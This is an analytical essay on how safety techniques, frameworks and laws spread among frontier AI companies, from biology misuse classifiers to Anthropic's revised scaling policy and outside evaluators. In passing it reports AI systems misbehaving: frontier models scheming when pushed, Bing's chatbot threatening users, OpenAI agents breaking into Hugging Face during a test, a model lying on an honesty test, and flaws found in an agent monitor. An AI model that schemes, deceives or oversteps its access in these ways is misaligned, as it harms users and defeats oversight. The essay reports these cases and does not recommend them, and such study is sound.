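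CADE Project's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that OpenAI had a monitor for chemical and biological threats on its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025. That was only about two months after Anthropic announced its classifiers. OpenAI had probably started work before Anthropic's announcement, since OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says it had been tracking such risks for two years. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, the first model it treated as highly capable in biology. OpenAI's statement at the time, reproduced in *GPT Agent is standing by*, described "always-on classifiers and reasoning monitors".

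OpenAI's filter had two stages. A fast classifier decided whether a conversation concerned biology, and a second one, which used more compute, examined those that did. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* reports that the monitor scored 84% on one set of tests and warns that sophisticated users might well get past it. The 84% figure is not comparable with Anthropic's because the companies used different questions.

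Anthropic published its own two-stage design in January 2026, after OpenAI had described its version. Anthropic's paper, by Cunningham and colleagues, cites OpenAI's design as related work, so OpenAI may have influenced Anthropic here. But engineers had been combining low-compute and high-compute classifiers in this way for more than 20 years, so both companies could also have taken the idea from older research.

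Google DeepMind gives much clearer credit. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their research informed probes now running in versions of Gemini that the public uses. They cite Anthropic's classifiers as evidence that this kind of monitoring works, and two Anthropic papers on probes as evidence that it can be cheap. They also tested one of Anthropic's formulas, which smooths a probe's score s from one word to the next:

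average now = 0.5 × s + 0.5 × previous average

The formula reacts more to a sustained pattern than to one suspicious word. If the average starts at zero, a single word with a score of 8 raises it to 4, and three in a row raise it to 7.

Google's researchers found that existing probes often failed on very long requests, where a short harmful passage can get lost among harmless text. They designed new ones that give more weight to the most suspicious part of a request. The best probe matched a full language model at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost, and it did better when it referred the uncertain 8% of cases to that model. But the new designs did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their methods. Google tested the probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, so the paper is evidence that a technique spread, but not that Google copied Anthropic's biology filter.

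OpenAI later began using similar technology. The company says two of its GPT-5.6 models have "newly added activation classifiers" that monitor the model's internal values and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. The models came out in 2026, after Anthropic and Google had both published their results, so OpenAI may have learned from either company or from earlier academic research, where the basic idea of a probe dates from 2016.

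Some kind of misuse filter has reached the third stage of adoption at these three companies, because it runs by default. The evidence from xAI is weaker, since its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) promises safeguards against malicious use, but a general promise counts only as an announcement.

### Interpretability and published rules

Probes are a practical product of interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Here too, Anthropic took in ideas from elsewhere before its own spread. Chris Olah worked on interpretability at OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic, which made it one of its specialities. Delaney and colleagues found that interpretability accounted for 24% of the safety papers from the three companies, and that Anthropic wrote roughly two-thirds of these. They suggested that this focus might reflect Anthropic's history and values more than any commercial incentive.

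In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic drew wide attention to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to understand. OpenAI trained one on GPT-4 in 2024, and Google DeepMind released a large collection for its Gemma models. But in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was giving this work lower priority, partly because simple probes had done better at detecting harmful requests. Probes, which also need less computing power, went into products, while sparse autoencoders remained mainly a research method.

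Written rules for how a model should behave also passed between companies in more than one direction. DeepMind published a set for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot, in September 2022, three months before *Constitutional AI*. When Anthropic published Claude's principles in May 2023, it said that some came from DeepMind's list. OpenAI released its rules, the Model Spec, in 2024 and later put them in the public domain. Anthropic replaced its list with a much longer constitution in January 2026. The constitution and the Model Spec both explain whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict, but the similarity doesn't prove copying, since every chatbot developer has to answer that question.

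80,000 Hours lists specifications of model behavior among the practical safety work that Karnofsky discusses. They are easy to publish, and outsiders can compare them with what a model does. Making a model follow them is harder, and Anthropic's 2026 safety plans still included new measures to ensure that Claude behaved as its constitution described.

### Was human feedback a safety advance or a commercial one?

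The methods that spread furthest also made products better, so their success may be evidence of customer demand and very little evidence of safety researchers' influence. Delaney and colleagues write that training with human feedback began as a safety technique, but consider more helpful answers its largest benefit to companies. Without this training, a language model may respond to a question by continuing the text plausibly, such as with more questions, instead of trying to answer it.

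Some critics of AI companies argue that human feedback also sped up a dangerous technology. It helped turn language models into something the public would use, and ChatGPT's success in late 2022 then led Google and others to invest far more in competing models. The research also gave Amodei's team a reason to want bigger models. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that they needed one strong enough to discuss human values with people. The earliest GPT model was too limited for this, and Amodei went on to help lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

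Christiano has defended the faster progress of those years. He argued that if developers had started later, they would have had more computing hardware ready to use, and AI could have advanced more abruptly. Critics reply that early progress also increased demand for chips, so manufacturers made more of them. If the critics are right, starting early did less to prevent a sudden advance than Christiano believes. It is also unclear how much human feedback contributed to the acceleration, because ChatGPT needed very large models as well.

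Companies would probably have looked for a method like human feedback anyway. Delaney and colleagues recall the launch of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which developed an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users. A company with a product like that wants more control over it, even if its managers have never worried about catastrophic risks. Safety researchers may have made human feedback available sooner. If so, their influence was real but much smaller than the method's near-universal use suggests.

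The reply to the commercial objection is that usefulness should count in a safety method's favour, because rivals most readily adopt measures that improve their products. If safety researchers had ignored human feedback because it was profitable, companies might have trained their chatbots with less attention to harm. This is sound advice about what to work on, but it offers no way to spread a measure that costs money without improving the product.

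Debate, another safety method from the same period, did not become standard in products. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of a system criticise each other's arguments, and a person judges which is right. Delaney and colleagues judged in 2024 that debate was too early in its development to help with existing products, and expected companies to prefer methods that brought benefits sooner. Some of the same researchers had proposed both methods, about a year apart and with similar aims, and the one that spread was the one that quickly improved products. But debate was also technically harder, so its lack of commercial appeal may not be the main reason it lagged.

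Weapons filters are a better test of safety influence because they make a product worse for some customers, and several companies deployed them anyway. But even a filter can have commercial value if it lets a company release a model it would otherwise hold back. Anthropic said that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Using a broad filter instead brought the model to market sooner, while also protecting the public from some of its uses.

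### Safety work that companies neglected

Delaney and colleagues also looked for areas of safety work with few papers and little prospect of stronger commercial incentives, and identified three. Safety by design, which includes formal proofs that a system will behave in a certain way, had two papers. Deliberately creating models that deceive or misbehave, so that researchers can test remedies on them, had one. Research on risks from interactions between AI systems had none.

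These counts exclude anything the companies kept private, and they end in July 2024. Interest in at least one of the areas has grown since then. By mid-2025, Karnofsky was describing research on deliberately misbehaving models as practical work that people could join. Some of the earlier neglect may therefore have occurred because the field was new rather than because it was costly.

Limits on how far AI systems pursue power or resources may create a more lasting conflict with profit. Only three of the 80 papers addressed this directly. Delaney and colleagues point out that the abilities to plan ahead and pursue a goal persistently make a system valuable for managing a supply chain, but could also make it dangerous. A developer that restricted these abilities might end up with a less useful product, and cheaper computing would not solve that problem.

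Rivals also seem slower to copy Anthropic's work on model welfare, which asks whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's system card for that model lacked the kind of alignment and welfare assessment he would expect from Anthropic. One blogger's complaint is weak evidence, and OpenAI may have done work that it didn't publish. But such an assessment takes staff time and brings most customers no obvious benefit, so a competitor could easily leave it out.

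## AI safety policies that spread between companies

A company can copy a rival's safety policy more easily than its safety methods, because it can publish a document without changing its models. Frontier safety frameworks spread from one company to twelve in about two years, and legislators then wrote the idea into law. But companies can rewrite their policies, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed the most demanding part of its own.

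### How an if-then policy works

Anthropic tied each conditional promise in its original policy to a set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The rule for chemical and biological weapons worked roughly like this:

1. Anthropic names a dangerous ability, in this case giving people with a basic technical education significant help in making such weapons.
2. It tests new models for that ability.
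3. If a model has the ability, or if Anthropic can't rule it out, the company applies the ASL-3 safeguards. These include filters on dangerous answers and protection against theft of the model's parameters.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic holds the model back until they are.

Anthropic reached the third step in May 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky explains that the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, though it had not shown that the risk was high.

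The fourth step gave the policy its force. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

This design makes a framework easy to adopt, because a company accepts limits on models it hasn't built yet and keeps selling the ones it has. The safety tax is close to zero at first and grows as the models improve, so a framework can spread quickly and later become hard to comply with.

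### From one company to twelve

METR worked on the idea with Karnofsky in 2023. Paul Christiano, who founded the research nonprofit that METR was then part of, also helped develop the idea.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2023 | METR, Christiano and Karnofsky develop the idea |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework |
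| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and companies at a summit in Seoul promise to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes a framework, 17 months after Anthropic, and xAI publishes a draft |
| August 2025 | xAI publishes a fuller version |
| Early 2026 | Twelve companies have frameworks |

GovAI counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with safety policies, but some of those policies are weak. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI's draft was mostly placeholders and that the fuller version came six months after the deadline xAI had accepted. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

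### How much of this was copying?

Few companies seem to have adopted safety policies because of Anthropic's example alone. In the eight months between its policy and the Seoul summit, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks, and Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the summit opened. Even these two had other reasons to publish. Karnofsky and METR were promoting the idea directly, and in autumn 2023 the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before a summit it was hosting.

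At the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month, and xAI released a draft. The shared deadline explains this timing much better than competition does.

Companies may also have expected regulation. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California's legislature passed a strict safety bill the same year, which the governor vetoed. A company that foresaw such rules had reason to write a framework early, if only to show legislators which rules it could accept. This may help explain why so many companies signed at Seoul, but not why several published their frameworks in the same month.

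Anthropic's influence is clearer in the content of the frameworks. GovAI writes that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and the promises made at Seoul had the same structure of risk thresholds and matching safeguards. Anthropic and METR probably supplied most of the design, while governments set the deadline. Website certificates spread in a similar way, as Let's Encrypt provided an example and browser makers applied pressure.

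### From company policy to law

Karnofsky had hoped from the start that voluntary policies would be a testing ground for regulation. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that policymakers care a great deal about which safety practices are feasible without slowing the industry, so they find it much easier to require something developers already do.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both enacted in 2025, require frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with the AI Act, accept similar duties. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that the company helped pass both state laws and a similar one in Illinois in early 2026. Anthropic therefore lobbied for these laws as well as providing a model for them. California's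 legislators also had independent advice, including *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), which was led by people from two universities and a think tank.

The laws made frameworks compulsory but left companies to decide what to put in them. Karnofsky acknowledges that legislators have not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. Gallagher attributes this to politics, arguing that passing any law meant working with the industry's existing approach.

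Anthropic used this freedom just before SB 53 took effect, when it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. According to Gallagher, this framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic says it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on the most severe risks and handle legal requirements elsewhere. That may be sincere, but a law that holds companies to whatever they write also gives them a reason to commit to less. California's Do Not Track law had a similar weakness, because a website could comply by disclosing that it ignored the signal.

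The penalties are also small. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which Anthropic would earn in about eight minutes at the $65 billion a year it expects to reach.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

In its February 2026 assessment of the policy, Anthropic considered the policy's effect inside the company a success. Its staff developed better filters against weapons requests because they had to meet the ASL-3 standard, and they implemented the whole standard at a reasonable cost.

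Karnofsky explains how a document could have this effect. Making a model hard to jailbreak involves many departments with different priorities. Engineers have to fit the filters into products, other staff have to handle complaints from blocked customers, and cloud companies that resell the model have to run the same filters. The policy gave all of them a publicly declared goal. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something very like it, but he is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

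The policy was less successful at persuading outsiders. Anthropic had expected that a model crossing a threshold would provide evidence for wider action by companies and governments. Instead, its models entered what Karnofsky calls a "grey zone". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

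Anthropic also found government action slower than it had hoped, and the next safeguards looked far more demanding. People generally understood the old policy to require that more capable models be protected against theft by state-backed hackers. The research organisation RAND has described security against the most capable of these attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or limiting deployment so severely that it would have a similar effect.

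Karnofsky also thought the prospect of a pause was distorting the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it could do itself great damage with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic's decisions were unreasonable, but he worked on them himself, and outsiders can't easily check whether he is right.

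He also thinks that a pause by one company would do little good at present, and that it would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies, and points out that METR's original proposal let a company continue if its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk. But under that proposal, a company that used this exception was supposed to have exhausted other options, and to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

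Some people remember Anthropic presenting the promise as much firmer. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He had also warned that protection against state-backed hackers was unachievable, and says almost every employee he spoke to dismissed the warning. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise.

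### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the company's own plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry. The two differ most clearly for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, and publish reports on the results, but this work may not achieve the recommended outcome.

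The new policy also ties some of Anthropic's promises to its competitors:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match their overall standard or delay until it can.
- If one competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model.

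The last of these is a written promise to adopt a rival's technique if it passes a cost test. The promise to match competitors resembles the cooperation that Askell and colleagues described, in which each company is more willing to be careful if it expects the others to be. But Anthropic will often know too little about its rivals to tell whether a condition applies. Karnofsky regards this part of the policy as a signal of intentions and thinks it can do little good or harm.

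Karnofsky expects more from two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals, and a Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff can use. He compares the roadmap's goals to a runner's personal best, which he thinks makes a better target than a world record. He hopes companies will compete on the quality of these documents rather than on the wording of their promises.

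### GovAI's criticisms and partial defence

GovAI first reacted rather negatively to Anthropic's new policy, then became more favourable after studying it. Its main concern was that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention, whereas a Risk Report that admits to a high risk while defending the release probably will not.

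GovAI also argued that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or a requirement that its board approve the release of very capable models. If competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should campaign harder for regulation. In an essay published in June, Amodei partly met this objection by calling for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by qualified outsiders, and for government power to block releases that pose unacceptable risks.

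In Anthropic's defence, GovAI pointed out that the promise to pause had never been absolute. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The October 2024 version widened this exception to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. GovAI already doubted that Anthropic would pause. It thought the company could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and later use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. GovAI preferred the last option because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little to the total risk. It also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in use.

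GovAI's remaining complaint is that Anthropic largely checks its own work. The company sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to remove from its public reports. Later revisions addressed this only in part. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now lets the separate trust that elects most of the board request an outside review and approve the reviewers. But since July 2026, Anthropic has had to show completely unedited Risk Reports to only 200 employees, although it had previously promised them to all staff with regular clearance.

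Anthropic has met some of its new goals. By April 2026 it had launched the security research projects it promised in February. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. Completed goals are better evidence than promises, but Anthropic chose these goals and decided when it had met them.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Less than two weeks earlier, more than 1,000 people had signed a statement criticising Anthropic's risk-taking, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement. It is unclear from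 the timing whether the criticism influenced the decision. The pause weakens the claim that Anthropic would never hold back a model without a binding promise, but it covers only general release, whereas the old promise also covered training.

### What rivals have done since

Anthropic's Risk Reports and Roadmaps have not yet spread as its first policy did. GovAI wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier company published its reasoning about risk in the same structured way, and there is little public evidence that any rival has adopted either document since. Laws may lead other companies to produce similar reports anyway. GovAI noted that the information in Risk Reports broadly matches what SB 53 and the EU Code already expect companies to provide, though much of that goes to officials rather than the public. If rivals publish comparable reports, it will again be hard to tell whether they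 are copying Anthropic or complying with the law.

Rivals were loosening or stretching their policies before Anthropic changed its own. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its policy that let it adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had widened a similar exception in its own policy six months earlier, so the exception may have spread along with the policy.

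Gallagher describes three alleged breaches that also came before Anthropic's revision:

- xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.
- OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity but did not clearly apply all the safeguards its framework required. It called the wording ambiguous.
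- Google released a much stronger version of a Gemini reasoning mode and relied on published risk tests of an earlier model. It said that it had run additional tests, but it did not publish them at the time.

The companies dispute at least part of each account, and no independent body settles such disputes before a release. Still, these cases suggest rivals didn't need Anthropic's revision as an excuse.

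OpenAI's conduct later in 2026 is harder to classify. In August it found preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level, for which the framework called for stronger safeguards.

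An if-then rule was now affecting a rival when compliance required substantial computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The rule was not the only reason for the monitoring. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both that incident and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk.

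OpenAI also began rewriting its framework just as a model was reaching the framework's highest level, which is when a company has most to gain from looser rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The evidence from 2026 shows OpenAI adding costly safeguards, but it doesn't settle whether the rewritten policy will be stricter.

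### Adler's case for a legal minimum

Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, argued in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* in April 2025 that nobody should rely on a race to the top alone. He accepts that competition can improve some kinds of safety, because customers notice when a model is unreliable or dishonest, and once one company fixes the problem, its rivals have to catch up. But this pressure does not ensure that every developer acts safely. That requires all relevant developers, including those least interested in safety, to adopt good enough practices. He cites Meta's 17-month delay as an example of how slow the process can be. He therefore wants to combine a race to the top with "lifting up the floor", meaning minimum safety practices for everyone.

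Rinehart (2026) takes the opposite view in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Rinehart argues that competition to release better models has itself created strong incentives to build better tools for aligning them. This is plausible for failures that customers experience every day, and Adler largely agrees about those. It is less convincing for rare disasters, because customers choosing a chatbot can't tell which developer has better safeguards against helping someone make a weapon.

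Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* makes a similar case to Adler's, arguing that New York already uses minimum standards in cybersecurity to keep competition from encouraging companies to cut corners. But RAISE and SB 53 provide only part of the minimum Adler wants. Developers must now have a framework, which Meta went without for 17 months, but the framework can be undemanding.

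Stricter minimum standards also have a drawback. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks the flexibility of SB 53 may be a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define best practices. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but she doesn't want the companies to write them either. She would follow the example of financial accounting in the United States, where an independent board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Amodei's proposal would allow a similar arrangement, in which the government authorises and inspects private testing organisations.

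### The White House accord

The federal government began by asking AI companies for commitments. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence; the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

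The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to some, with SpaceX now representing xAI, which it owns. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has to do:

| By | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that its models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
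| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated roadmap for its technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check that it is complying |

The commitment to hire an auditor goes further than Anthropic's policy, which requires outside review of a Risk Report only in limited circumstances. The roadmap resembles the one Anthropic introduced in February, but a government that wanted companies to plan their safety work could easily have asked for a roadmap without Anthropic's example.

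Like the state laws, the accord lets each company write its own standards. Gallagher had warned in the spring that auditing achieves little if those standards are weak, because a company can pass an audit by following rules that require almost nothing. Stan adds that the companies have set no deadline for finishing the audits. When the companies signed the accord, the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but the December commitments are still voluntary.

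## Whether influence requires a leading model

In 2023 Anthropic had few customers by today's standards, but it already trained models close to the frontier. So we can't tell from its early influence whether a developer needs one of the best models to change what its rivals do. Karnofsky and Anthropic's leaders think a leading model helps a great deal. Critics think that building one speeds up the AI race, and that a company with somewhat less capable models could do the same safety research. Groups such as METR are a useful test of both views because they have no model to sell.

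### The case for staying at the frontier

Some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so only the companies that build those models can test remedies early. Anthropic had no reason to block nearly all biology questions until it built Fable 5. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he hopes developers will also find ways to make AI systems less likely to scheme, which means secretly working against the people who run them. One of his ideas is to search a model's training for cases where it was accidentally rewarded for lying, cheating or seeking power, and remove them. To learn whether this works, a developer must control the training of a model that is able to scheme.

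Customers also reveal problems that laboratory tests miss. The prototype of Anthropic's weapons filter would have blocked far too many ordinary requests. Karnofsky notes that many customers require AI companies to delete every conversation. If an AI system then caused a disaster, investigators might blame the user and never find out what the system had done. He suggests compromises, such as storing records securely for a limited time or offering extra usage to customers who share some data. A company needs customers to find out which compromises they would accept.

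Amodei argues that if a company competes well and still manages the risks, "the gravitational pull you exert is so great" that others have reason to follow, because regulators, job applicants and some customers respond to its success. Karnofsky was once unsure that any company could do this, and thought Anthropic might have to choose between becoming irrelevant and behaving like everyone else. By 2025 he considered it "an extremely credible participant in the AI race" that still put safety first. Its success is good evidence against an executive's claim that safety work would ruin the company. It doesn't show whether, or by how much, safety work slowed Anthropic's growth, since nobody knows how fast the company would have grown without it.

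A leading model also attracts engineers. If Anthropic fell behind, its rivals would be under less pressure to improve their safety practices to compete for staff.

These arguments apply best to safeguards that developers have to test on dangerous models or with millions of users. They apply less well to written rules for how a model should behave, which DeepMind published before Anthropic did.

### The critics' case

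Anthropic can't study the most capable models without building them, and critics argue that each better model pushes Anthropic's rivals to move faster. They say a company that accepts this harm for the sake of research should be very sure the research requires it. One critic thinks there is a less than 50% chance that it does.

Some critics propose that Anthropic deliberately stay slightly behind the leading models and compete on product design. One guess is that a model 25% worse would be nearly as profitable. Researchers at such a company could still study deception, build filters and publish their methods. If the company couldn't survive that way, some of these critics would rather it closed.

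The guess about profits is the weakest part of this proposal, because business customers can often switch models quickly and may not stay with a worse one. A company that stays behind would also finish some safeguards late. If a rival were the first to build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer six months behind would have to wait six months to test its filters on a model of its own with that ability. By then, the rival's model might already be in public use.

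But the critics are right that progress at the frontier has become very fast. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI now speeds up Anthropic's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI systems doing research probably caused most of the acceleration.

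This estimate doesn't measure whether Anthropic makes its rivals faster. However, Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the same assessment before publishing it, to protect information that it said "could accelerate other AI developers". The company therefore agrees that its knowledge could speed up its rivals if they obtained it. It can keep research results secret, but rivals can still see its products and hire its staff.

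Anthropic's finances also make it harder to slow down. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. To meet these commitments, Anthropic needs its sales to keep growing. It still has some freedom to slow down, since it stopped the general release of new advanced models in November, but a long delay would now be far more expensive than in 2023.

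### Would rivals race anyway?

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic's withdrawal would change little, because most of its competitors want to race. He imagines them responding, "Now we have a better chance of winning". In his view, critics treat AI companies as if they had all agreed to be careful and Anthropic had broken the agreement. He compares Anthropic to someone surrounded by tigers in the wilderness, who isn't betraying anyone by fighting back.

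Wiblin suggested that the critics may have been right earlier. In 2019 the main developers were OpenAI and DeepMind, and Anthropic joined them in 2021. The leaders of all three were worried about AI, so one company's decision to slow down might have influenced the others. Karnofsky accepted that cautious people once had more power to slow progress, but he thought the effect would have been moderate and the field would have done little with the extra time. He said a slowdown would be worth much more today and that he would like to see one.

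That last point partly helps his critics, because if time is more valuable now, any speed Anthropic adds to the race does more harm. Karnofsky was also answering a more extreme proposal than theirs. He described safety-minded people leaving AI companies altogether, not one company following a few months behind. Rivals also sometimes react to each other's products, as Google did to ChatGPT. Karnofsky is probably right that most companies would race without Anthropic, but they might not race as fast.

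His reply also limits what he can expect from his own plan, because competitors who ignore Anthropic's views on how fast to go may also ignore its views on safety. He can answer that a cheap filter is much easier to copy than a decision to slow down, but then rivals will mostly copy the measures that cost them little.

Some critics think Anthropic should have tried harder to reach an agreement to slow down, for instance by hiring full-time professional negotiators. In one online exchange, a critic guessed that a serious attempt to coordinate with OpenAI and Google would have had about a 10% chance of success. Another participant guessed 1% to 2% and pointed out that such an agreement might break antitrust law.

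### Evaluators with no model to sell

Besides its part in the first frontier safety frameworks, METR developed a way of measuring AI that companies now use. Its time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can finish. Skilled people do each task first, so METR knows how long it takes them. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that can be written like this:

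P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of finishing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of finishing an eight-hour one.

OpenAI included this measurement in the outside evaluations it arranged for GPT-5. A few months earlier, it had also brought in outside testers for o3. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs and said it had given assessors early versions of the model.

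Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, reported in December 2024 that several of the six frontier models it tested could scheme when researchers strongly pushed them to pursue a goal. It has since tested OpenAI's models for deception, scheming and sabotage, most recently GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. METR also evaluated that model before its release. OpenAI has therefore kept using both groups' tests for more than a year across several generations of models, which is better evidence of adoption than a single announcement.

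Apollo and METR have also examined the companies' own safeguards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent scheming. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

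Goodfire, a more recent example, builds interpretability tools, and OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to have its researchers use them to watch for problems during training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, a frontier company very highly valued the methods of a firm with no competing chatbot. But Mowshowitz thinks the new arrangement resembles contract work, and its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers.

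None of these groups needed a share of the market for AI models. They needed something that a company could use on its existing systems, and what they asked of companies was less demanding than adopting a safeguard. An outside test takes staff time and may produce bad news, but it doesn't make the product refuse more questions, and the company decides what to do about the result. METR and Apollo are therefore good evidence that outsiders can spread methods of measurement, but weaker evidence that they could spread restrictions that make a product less useful.

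### Access inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these tests miss some of the most serious risks. A company may use a model internally long before the public can, and safety also depends on the company's procedures. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

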